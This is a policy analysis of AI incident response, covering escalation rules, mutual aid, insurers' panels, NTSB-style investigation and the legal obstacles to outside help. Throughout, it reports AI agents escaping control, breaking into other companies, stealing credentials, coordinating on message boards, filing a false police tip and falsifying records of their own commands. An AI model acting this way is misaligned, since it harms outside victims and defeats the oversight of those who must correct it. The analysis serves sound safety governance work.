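A network needs a rule for when it should be called in. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that officials would apply in order. They would first check that AI helped cause the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. Three kinds of event would then trigger an international response immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

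For other incidents, officials would ask whether several smaller events share a cause and should count together, how severe the harm is, whether containing it takes more than one country, and whether it could do permanent damage abroad. They would also look for near-misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere. They would then label each incident "escalate" for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, or "discard".

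Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. They borrow this idea from the International Health Regulations, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The exercise was useful for finding gaps, such as a severity scale that handled psychological harm badly. But the researchers chose both the criteria and the incidents, and ten cases are too few to tell how often the rules would raise a false alarm in daily use.

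In the July attack, an agent escaped and broke into another company. That seems to be a clear loss of developer control, so it should have triggered an immediate response. But Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that a trigger works only if the person applying it has the necessary data, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had that data at the time. A workable rule would let a victim raise the alarm based on what it could see.

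Referral should also have a lower threshold than full escalation. Calling an experienced responder by mistake wastes a few minutes, but summoning several governments by mistake wastes far more time and makes people slower to answer next time. The "alert" category would suit most referrals. It could also define when signatories of the Paris Call should send the alerts they have promised.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) proposes deciding more of the response in advance. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in particular scenarios, what would trigger those actions and which resources they would commit. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might have to post a bond that it would lose if it didn't act as promised.

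Such a registry could show, for example, that three developers were all counting on the same outside expert. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more freedom and bargaining power. A developer might accept a narrower promise, such as making one experienced responder available by phone within an hour.

### Retained firms and insurers' panels

A company could avoid depending on its competitors by hiring a response firm on a *retainer*. Unlike a mutual aid partner, which can refuse, the firm must help when called. The contract typically sets the hourly rate and how quickly the firm must respond, and clients can often use leftover prepaid hours for drills.

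A busy firm also concentrates experience. If it had 200 clients and each had a severe incident once in 20 years, it would handle ten a year. Under mutual aid, many companies would share those incidents, and each would gain only a little experience. On the pooling model's learning curve, the firm's team would work much faster than theirs.

Many companies reach these firms through their cyber insurer. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme studied this system in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (2021). The insurer keeps a panel of law firms, forensic investigators and other specialists it has approved in advance. After an attack, the victim calls a hotline. A lawyer from the panel usually takes charge and brings in a forensic firm, and the insurance pays for much of the work. Because insurers send many victims to the same firms, a fairly small group of responders gets much of the business.

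A panel is therefore already a referral system, and it works for victims who know nothing about incident response. It affects the service in several ways:

| | How a panel can help | How it can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The victim has one number to call, and the insurer has already vetted the firms | A victim that prefers its own firm may have to wait for the insurer's approval |
| Price | The insurer can negotiate lower rates in return for regular work | Low rates may drive away the best specialists or shorten investigations |
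| Quality | The insurer can compare firms over many cases and drop poor ones | It may favour firms that close cases cheaply over those that find the cause |
| Shared lessons | A few firms see patterns across many victims | Clients' confidentiality and lawyers' caution keep much of this from everyone else |

Insurers are well placed to compare responders because they have claims from many victims, although they would have to adjust for severity. They could publish how long similar incidents took to contain, without naming clients, and whether a firm's experience made a difference. They could also require panel firms to write a short directory entry for each AI incident.

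A panel or retainer is probably the best first choice for a company that merely uses AI. Most of its incidents will involve stolen credentials, exposed data or excessive permissions, which response firms know well. But the company should check that its insurance covers incidents an AI agent causes without an attacker. A policy that pays out after "unauthorised access" may not clearly apply if the company gave the agent its access.

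A frontier developer has a harder choice because few commercial firms have worked on a control incident. A firm could gain this experience if several developers retained it, though that would take years at the rate of severe incidents in the pooling model. Until then, the people who know most about stopping a misbehaving frontier model will often work for a competitor.

### A request between two competing AI developers

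Suppose a developer finds one Saturday morning that agents in a test have stolen internal credentials. Staff have stopped the test but suspect that other copies of the model are still running. The developer's coordinator phones a competitor that dealt with something similar last year and describes the agents' behaviour, the steps taken so far and the help needed, but not how the developer built the model.

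The competitor could lend an incident leader who has shut down a whole family of models and an infrastructure engineer who has traced a model's running copies. Both would join by video within the hour. A researcher who can read transcripts for signs of hidden coordination would be more useful on Monday, after the urgent work. The competitor should choose people from its safety and security teams, since they are less likely than model designers to have a use for the borrower's commercial secrets.

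These helpers would need less access than the borrower might fear. To help contain the incident, they would need a diagram of the test environment, a list of running jobs, and relevant logs with passwords and customer data removed. They would not need the model's weights or details of its training. They could watch a shared screen while the borrower's staff typed the commands. The researcher might later need to run experiments on the model, but could run them on the borrower's machines. Everyone should talk over a channel that the agents cannot read, because agents with stolen credentials may have access to the company's chat system.

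Whether calling an outside helper saves time depends on how much was arranged beforehand. By the pooling model's estimate, an experienced helper could have saved OpenAI about 1 hour 40 minutes on July 19. If calling and briefing the helper took 45 minutes, the net saving would be about 55 minutes. If the two companies' lawyers first had to negotiate for even two hours, asking for help would delay the shutdown.

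The utilities' agreement covers most of what the two companies would need to settle, but several of its terms would have to change:

| Question | Utilities' storm agreement | Possible terms for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Any company that has signed | A named coordinator, on duty at all hours |
| Who decides? | The lender, with no duty to help | The lender, but it must answer within an hour |
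| Who directs the helpers? | The borrower, through the lender's supervisors | The borrower's incident leader; helpers advise and do not operate systems |
| Who pays? | The borrower, at cost, within 60 days | The same |
| Who bears liability? | Usually the borrower, for injury and property damage | Usually the borrower, but also for lost data, leaked secrets and interrupted service |
| What may helpers keep or repeat? | No clause | General lessons about containment, but no files or model details |
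| When can the lender recall them? | At any time | At any time, after handing over their notes |

The liability clause needs the most rewriting. The utilities' version covers injuries and damaged property, but a bad suggestion from an AI expert is more likely to destroy evidence or take a service offline. A company will hesitate to lend its experts if it might have to pay for a competitor's lost revenue.

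The confidentiality clause should still let helpers use some of what they learn. Otherwise, the lender would gain nothing from the experience and could not pass it on to the next victim. The agreement should also specify what helpers may do if they discover a danger to the public that the borrower has not reported. Competition law limits what the companies can discuss, so their lawyers would have to check the agreement before anyone relied on it.

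Developers that sign a mutual aid agreement also need to test it. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents at a meeting organised by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. The meeting's report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, concluded that response capacity "exists on paper only", with plans that many organisations had never tested. Two developers could test their agreement in an afternoon. One would call the other without warning, describe an invented incident, and measure how long it took to get a suitable expert onto the call with the right logs on the screen.

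### When the lender needs its own staff

Mutual aid works only if the lender can spare people. In the pooling model, each company is dealing with a severe incident about 4% of the time. If incidents are independent, a company that calls one partner has about a 4% chance of finding it busy, and a company that calls two has about a 0.15% chance of finding both busy.

Common-cause incidents, which strike every member at once, make a partner much more likely to be busy when a company needs help. If they make up a tenth of the company's incidents, its partner will be busy for about 13% of its requests. If they make up half, its partner will be busy for about 52%. Signing up more partners would not bring these figures below 10% and 50%, because all partners are busy in a common-cause incident.

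Utilities sometimes face a mild form of this problem. The US Department of Energy's *Situation Report* (2024) of October 10 reports that at least 50,000 workers from 41 states, the District of Columbia and Canada responded to Hurricane Helene. On October 7, about 190,000 customers in the Carolinas were still without power while another hurricane, Milton, headed for Florida. The department reported that utilities were moving crews into Florida while keeping those they needed in the Carolinas. They could plan for both because they knew roughly where Milton would strike. A company that hears of a new AI failure may not know whether it will be hit next, so its safest course is to keep its experts at home.

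In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. If OpenAI had asked Anthropic for help that week, it would have wanted the same people Anthropic needed for the search. News of OpenAI's incident kept experts busy at Anthropic even though the two companies' incidents had different technical causes.

Retained firms can run out of people too. A firm with three teams could easily serve 200 clients if their incidents came at random, but not if a flaw in a popular model caused incidents at 20 of them in one week. A response firm can even cause many incidents at once, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024, when a faulty update to its security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A developer that hires a firm should ask how many other clients have the same guarantee, and which clients the firm would help first if they all called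 at once.

After Hurricane Sandy, utilities decided that voluntary lending between regions was not enough for the largest disasters. The storm had affected or involved every regional group, and there was no national plan for sharing crews. The utilities merged three small groups in the Northeast and created a category called a "national response event". When the industry declares one, it pools all available workers, and a national team overseen by executives from every region decides where they go.

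AI developers could agree on a similar rule. If incidents at several companies had the same cause, a coordinator would stop arranging one-to-one loans and put the few experienced responders on a call with all the victims. The responders' remaining time would go first to companies whose agents were still harming outsiders, then to those that had contained the damage but not found the cause. Companies would have to accept this order before they knew where they would stand in it. The coordinator would also need some responders who did not work for any of the developers, because developers could call their own staff back.

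## Specialist bodies that investigate one incident after another

A body that specializes in investigating incidents could supply such people. Its staff would not work for any of the developers, and the same small group would learn from each new case. But unlike responders, investigators usually arrive after the danger has passed, to find out why an incident happened.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

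The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency with about 400 staff. It investigates civil aviation accidents and the most serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. After a major crash, it sends a "go team" of specialists who take turns being on call. The team ranges from three or four people to more than a dozen. An investigator-in-charge leads the team, and each specialist runs a group that studies one subject, such as the engines, the weather or the crew's actions.

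Major airline crashes are too rare to keep a team in practice. But the board also handles more than a thousand smaller aviation accidents a year, most of them involving private planes, so its investigators do the same kind of work all the time. In the pooling model, an AI body would have only about five severe cases a year. It could stay in practice by investigating near-misses too.

The board's work on the Boeing 737 shows what one investigator can learn from a series of rare events. In 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the board could not establish why. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In 1996 an Eastwind Airlines crew regained control of a 737 that had rolled unexpectedly, and they could describe what they had felt. Investigators compared the three events and tested the parts. In 1999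 they concluded that a valve had probably jammed and turned the rudder the opposite way to the pilot's command. The board then reopened the 1991 case and revised its conclusion. Each event happened at a different airline, so no airline could have made the comparison from its own records.

An agency of this size can't employ experts on every aircraft, so the NTSB invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to join an investigation as *parties*. Their engineers help establish the facts, under the direction of the board's specialists. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers. They may propose conclusions, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the cause. Boeing was a party to the rudder investigation and argued that the pilots might have caused the USAir crash, but the board disagreed.

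One weakness of the party system is that companies help to investigate accidents they may have to pay for. RAND, a research organisation, warned of this in *Safety in the Skies* (2000) and urged the board to make more use of outside experts. But the board sets the terms on which companies take part. In 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information about a door plug that had blown out of a 737 in flight, after the company gave reporters details of the investigation.

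The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but it cannot order anyone to act on its findings. It has made more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have adopted over 80% of them. The board itself judges whether a response is good enough, and the figure doesn't account for how long the response took. Around 1970, the board called for automatic systems to stop train collisions, but US railways didn't finish installing them until 2020, 12 years after Congress made them compulsory. Still, the adoption rate suggests that investigators can have a lot of influence without the power to give orders, as long as they can get the evidence and publish their findings. Similarly, Dahlin and Baum's study of railways found that outside agencies' recommendations helped companies learn from other companies' accidents.

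### Delegating an investigation to another country

Many countries have too few air accidents to maintain an experienced team. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. That country may delegate all or part of the investigation to another country by mutual consent. It often does so because the other country has more experience, though the annex does not require this. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative.

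EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts in 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Because the plane came down in international waters, the right to investigate belonged to Egypt, where it was registered. Egypt delegated the investigation to the NTSB, which already had experience recovering a wreck from the sea after the crash of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island in 1996.

In 2002 the NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs had brought the plane down, but it could not determine why he made them. Delegating the investigation had given Egypt access to experience it lacked, but its authorities did not trust the finding and blamed a mechanical fault instead. They had some reason for suspicion even if the finding was right, because an American agency had cleared an American-built aircraft.

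AI has no equivalent of Annex 13. If Australia wanted another country's AI institute to help investigate the breach of its Medicare statistics portal by an OpenAI agent, for example, it would first have to negotiate who leads, who sees the logs and whether OpenAI has to cooperate. Governments could settle these questions in advance and give the developer's country and the victim's country one representative each in the investigation.

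### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to a go team for AI so far was a group of three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by them on July 29, 2026, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

METR had published a list of questions for such investigations the day before. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agreement with OpenAI covered close equivalents of six of these questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

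Three questions from METR's list were out of scope: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and how to correct it. Another developer would probably have found the answers to these questions the most useful, because they bear on whether its own models might do the same.

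OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also didn't cover the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. An NTSB team would be similarly restricted if it could examine the pilots but not the airline's maintenance or supervision.

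OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. They received the full record of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to ask questions and run more analysis, and again on August 15 and 16 to work with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen.

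The extra visits substantially changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such falsifications, all apparently small tests. The falsification matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to reconstruct an incident, and a report written after the original two days would have missed it.

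### Checking whether the evidence was complete

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they tested how much the company's selection of transcripts had left out. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

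With the larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of messages, they would have matched 99 or more of the 100 about 4% of the time. The set was therefore nearly complete, although many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's activity.

This method is the kind of experience that a standing investigator can carry from one case to the next. It reveals nothing about how OpenAI trains its models, and Wijk and colleagues published it in enough detail for others to copy. But it needed an independent record of the agents' messages to sample from, and most incidents probably won't have one.

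The three investigators could also read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators found some mistakes only after a while, and they expect that others remain.

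GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted its transcripts on a competitor's servers, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines.

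As usual, METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the safeguards that had blocked some of their work. The investigation depended on all of this, and OpenAI could have refused any of it. A standing body that did five investigations a year at the same cost would have a computing bill of about $2 million. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could afford to pay for its own analysis.

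OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the two sides exchanged drafts for more than three weeks. The company allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained over 100. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

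### The agreement with Anthropic

METR's second large case began within weeks. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for an independent review by METR. By September 9, Anthropic and METR had signed an agreement covering the four break-ins that Claude models committed during security tests. The terms Anthropic described were more generous than OpenAI's in several ways.

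| | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, from September |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |
| Period | June 26 to July 13 | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees free to share confidential information |
| Cases | One attack by many agents | Four incidents, each involving agents that worked alone |
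| Result | Report published after four weeks | No report listed by November 23 |

Neither METR nor Anthropic has published an account of their negotiations, so it is unclear whether METR learned from its first case and asked for better terms in its second. METR's August 26 report listed too little time, a narrow period and incomplete data among its limitations, and the agreement announced two weeks later addressed all three. But METR had set out the access that investigators might need in July, before either case. Anthropic also had its own reasons to be generous, since it had just withdrawn its first explanation of the incidents.

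The request for evidence led Anthropic's staff to the fourth incident before the investigation had begun. Having to hand over a complete set of records can expose gaps that an internal search missed.

No one can yet judge whether METR investigated the second case better than the first. Eight weeks from September 9 ended on November 4, though the work may have started later or run over. On November 23, METR's list of publications included a review of Anthropic's risk report and an assessment of how far AI was speeding up its research, but nothing on the four incidents. The list also shows METR applying its experience elsewhere. In October it published a warning that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. It also reported that month on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, after a similar test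 at Anthropic in the spring.

METR's secrecy rules may slow this kind of learning. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but an investigator who recognises a pattern from another company's model may be unable to tell a colleague. The NTSB has less of this problem because it publishes most of the factual evidence from its investigations. METR could reduce the problem by assigning at least one person to consecutive cases at different developers, if the developers agreed.

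### From visits to a permanent presence

On October 15 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Anthropic requires evaluators to be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

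Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. It could not veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This was a change from an earlier METR review, published on October 20, over which Anthropic had a veto, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use that veto or redact anything. Under the new terms, it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

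A team permanently embedded at a company could investigate an incident much faster because it would already know the company's systems, logs and staff. This would help with the problem found among heart surgeons, whose skill carried over poorly from one hospital to another. But investigators who share an office with the company's staff for months may also find it harder to criticise them. Bank regulators also use embedded supervisors, and sometimes rotate them for this reason.

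In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's right to redact mattered more than its lack of a veto. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, and METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. An incident investigation might need fewer redactions than a study of research methods. But readers of this assessment have to take a good deal on trust, and other developers cannot learn from the redacted evidence.

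### An evaluator that reported its own incident

The UK AI Security Institute was in a different position, because the incident it reported on August 4 happened during its own security test. It had designed the test and had the records of what happened.

Because the institute reported promptly, Wijk and colleagues could cite its report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The institute also sees models from several developers, which gives it some of the breadth an investigator needs.

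But the institute should not be the only judge of its own test. Anthropic was conducting its own analysis by the end of August, but it had built most of the misbehaving agents, so it also had an interest in the explanation. An outsider could have asked how much the test design and the model each contributed. Similarly, the US Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because investigators may have to criticise the department's own regulators. The institute could still lend its staff to investigations of other organisations' incidents.

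### Can an investigator be independent on the company's terms?

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation, but called the team "way too small" and the scope far too narrow. The reader asked why nobody independent was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The investigators themselves supplied the strongest evidence for the critics. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This awareness affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise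 have been blunter.

Gyges (2026) criticized METR more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

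METR has never claimed the role that Gyges says it cannot fill. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In answering the charge of overclaiming, METR also concedes that someone else would have to provide the oversight. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR does not have a regulator's legal powers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that talk of auditing and verifying is premature. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Until a standard exists, she would rather have companies make their evidence public so that many people can examine it. Any one investigator's independence would then matter less, but only if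 companies publish the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how much they may hold back.

The best practical defence of METR's work is that the alternative in July was no outside investigation. OpenAI had no duty to let anyone in, yet it extended the work twice and provided data that made the findings less comfortable for the company. This is a good reason to value the report, but it gives no assurance about a company with more to hide, which could set a narrower scope or not ask for an investigation.

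The NTSB also depends on companies, since it needs help from Boeing's engineers to understand Boeing's planes. But Boeing does not choose the questions, the dates or what the board may publish about the cause. An AI investigator could likewise get help from the developer's staff without letting the developer decide these things.

### Who should have the power to investigate

GovAI proposes making independent investigations of serious incidents mandatory. A company could then no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting an investigator, and investigators would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But the law would also have to specify who chooses the investigator, because if the company could choose and pay one of several competing firms, they would have a new reason to please it. The law would also need to let the investigator set the scope. Otherwise, a company could meet its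 obligation by limiting the investigation to questions that suit it.

A government agency with a right of access would solve more of these problems. The 2025 proposal for a national security incident regime would have an agency coordinate containment and then investigate causes. The agency could demand logs, interview staff and require a company to preserve a model. But it would have trouble hiring, because the few people who can investigate a misbehaving frontier model can earn far more at a developer. To get around this, it could use something like the party system, with its own investigator-in-charge leading METR's researchers, the developer's engineers and the victim's security staff.

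The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, shows how fragile such a body can be. It was loosely modelled on the NTSB. Its members came from government and industry, served part-time and could not compel anyone to give evidence. The board still produced a highly critical report in 2024 on how hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An AI board would need full-time staff, legal powers and protection from sudden dismissal, and only Congress could provide all of these.

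Several accredited bodies would be harder to shut down or capture than a single one. A regulator could certify them, assign cases by rota and publish the rules on conflicts of interest, so that no company picked its own investigator. But each body would gain less experience. In the pooling model, ten firms have 15 severe incidents in three years. If the time per case falls by 20% with each doubling of cases handled, a single body that had investigated all 15 would need about 41% as long for its next case as for its first. If three bodies had shared the incidents equally, each would need about 56% as long.

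A single body would also be too busy at times. If each investigation took eight weeks, it would already have at least one under way when about 54% of new incidents arrived. More than one team is therefore needed, but the teams could belong to the same organisation. A sensible compromise would be one public body with the legal powers and a shared archive of methods and findings, and two or three accredited groups to do much of the technical work. The public body could start with only the worst incidents, while the groups handle near-misses voluntarily.

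Until a law gives somebody such powers, developers could improve their agreements with investigators by signing them before any incident, letting the investigators choose the questions and dates, and having a neutral person settle disputes over redactions. A developer that wants credit for openness would lose little by accepting these terms, and an investigator could refuse to work without them.

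### When investigators and responders need each other

At a crash site, firefighters and medics work first, and the NTSB's team arrives hours later. In AI incidents, the emergency response and the investigation are less clearly separated. For example, OpenAI was still shutting down a saved version of the model on the day it agreed to METR's investigation.

The two jobs can also conflict. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. This was sound containment, but it prevented METR and Redwood from running new tests of how the model behaved in other circumstances. Responders should preserve a sealed copy of the model, its environment and the logs before they change anything, if they can do so without prolonging the danger. An investigator could later work with the model on an isolated machine.

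Investigators can help future responders by publishing urgent findings early. The NTSB can issue recommendations long before it establishes the cause of an accident. METR's discovery of falsified commands would have been worth sending to every developer the day its researchers confirmed it, because it shows that responders should not trust an agent's transcript unless another record supports it. The report came out ten days after the third visit ended, which is fast for an investigation but later than a warning should arrive.

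An experienced investigator could also join a call during an incident and tell the responders what to look for. But anyone who advises on containment should not lead the investigation into whether it went well. Only three people have done METR's kind of work at OpenAI, so one emergency call could disqualify a large share of the world's experienced investigators from leading the investigation. A standing body should therefore keep two lists, one of people who may advise during an incident and one of people who will stay out until the investigation begins.

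## Letting outsiders in despite secrecy, liability and competition law

Even an expert on the right list cannot help until the developer's lawyers agree to let them in. Companies can settle some legal questions by contract before an incident, but others need a change in the law.

### Reasons to refuse help

Lawsuits are the most obvious worry. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI in one week of October. Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against Meta and have little to do with runaway agents. But a company with so many open cases has reason to worry about every new document, because opponents can demand relevant records before trial.

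Trade secret law lets a company sue someone who misuses its confidential information, but misuse is hard to prove. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit by the AI developer xAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees. A signed agreement with a visiting expert would make a claim easier to prove, but the expert would still remember what they saw. Companies face this risk from their own staff too. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors accuse a former employee of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. A supervised two-day visitor may pose less risk than an employee with years of access.

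Theft of a model's weights is worse than the loss of most secrets, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards and no court could reliably recover every copy. The best protection is to keep the weights where helpers cannot copy them.

Outsiders may also see users' private data. Two ChatGPT users have proposed a class action over outside companies' reviews of conversations, which they say took place without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Transcripts of internal tests are safer to share but can still expose private data. The July intruders accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, so a record of the attack could contain data belonging to people who had never used OpenAI's products.

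The table lists the main protections, including those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but no law protects a company from embarrassment in front of its rivals. Competition law can also make rivals nervous about helping, because competitors who exchange plans may end up restricting competition.

| Reason to refuse | Existing protection | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Legal privilege for some documents | Protection for technical findings that staff can freely use and share |
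| Regulators | Limits on how they use threat information shared under the 2015 Act | Similar limits for control incidents that involve no hacking |
| Trade secrets | Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements | Agreed rules on what a helper may reuse |
| Theft of weights | Criminal law and technical security | A tested way to run experiments without releasing the weights |
| Users' privacy | Privacy law and removal of personal details | Clear notice to users that emergency responders may see some data |
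| Embarrassment | Confidentiality agreements | A neutral host that can pass on lessons without naming the company |
| Competition law | An exemption for cybersecurity help in the 2015 Act | A permanent exemption that clearly covers misbehaving agents |

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Act lets US companies share *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures* with one another and with the government. An indicator might be the address of an attacker's server, a malicious file or a description of how an intruder got past a security control. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

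If the company follows these rules, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the information. Giving the information to the federal government does not waive legal privilege, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. Regulators may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities. None of this protects the company from a lawsuit over the security failure it reported.

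The competition clause matters most for referral because it covers assistance as well as information. Competitors do not break antitrust law by helping one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. They still may not fix prices, divide up customers or exchange plans for future competition. A developer could therefore lend a rival an engineer to trace stolen credentials, but the two companies should not agree on when each will release its next model.

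The Act would probably have covered much of what OpenAI and Hugging Face told each other in July. Its definition of a threat concerns unauthorised harm to computers or information, and does not require a human attacker. Anthropic's false police tip would be a harder case, since the model used a public form and did not break into any system. The Act's protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing but not advice, so a helper who recommends shutting down the wrong service would need a contract to protect them.

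Congress wrote the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse for six weeks during a government shutdown. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses by November 23, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

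Banks, utilities and other industries want a longer renewal that keeps the protections in place through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The Trump administration has also called for a multiyear renewal. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On December 8 the House introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19 that would also extend the Act. A longer renewal may be easier in the next Congress because Paul is leaving the chair.

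Information that companies share before the Act lapses stays protected, but information they first share during a lapse is not. An incident could easily begin during a lapse, so a mutual aid agreement should state what the companies will still do if the Act has expired. Otherwise their lawyers would have to work that out during the emergency.

### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

For almost 20 years, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let US officials discuss security privately with companies that run essential services. US law normally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The Department of Homeland Security (2022) exempted CIPAC from this requirement in the council's charter.

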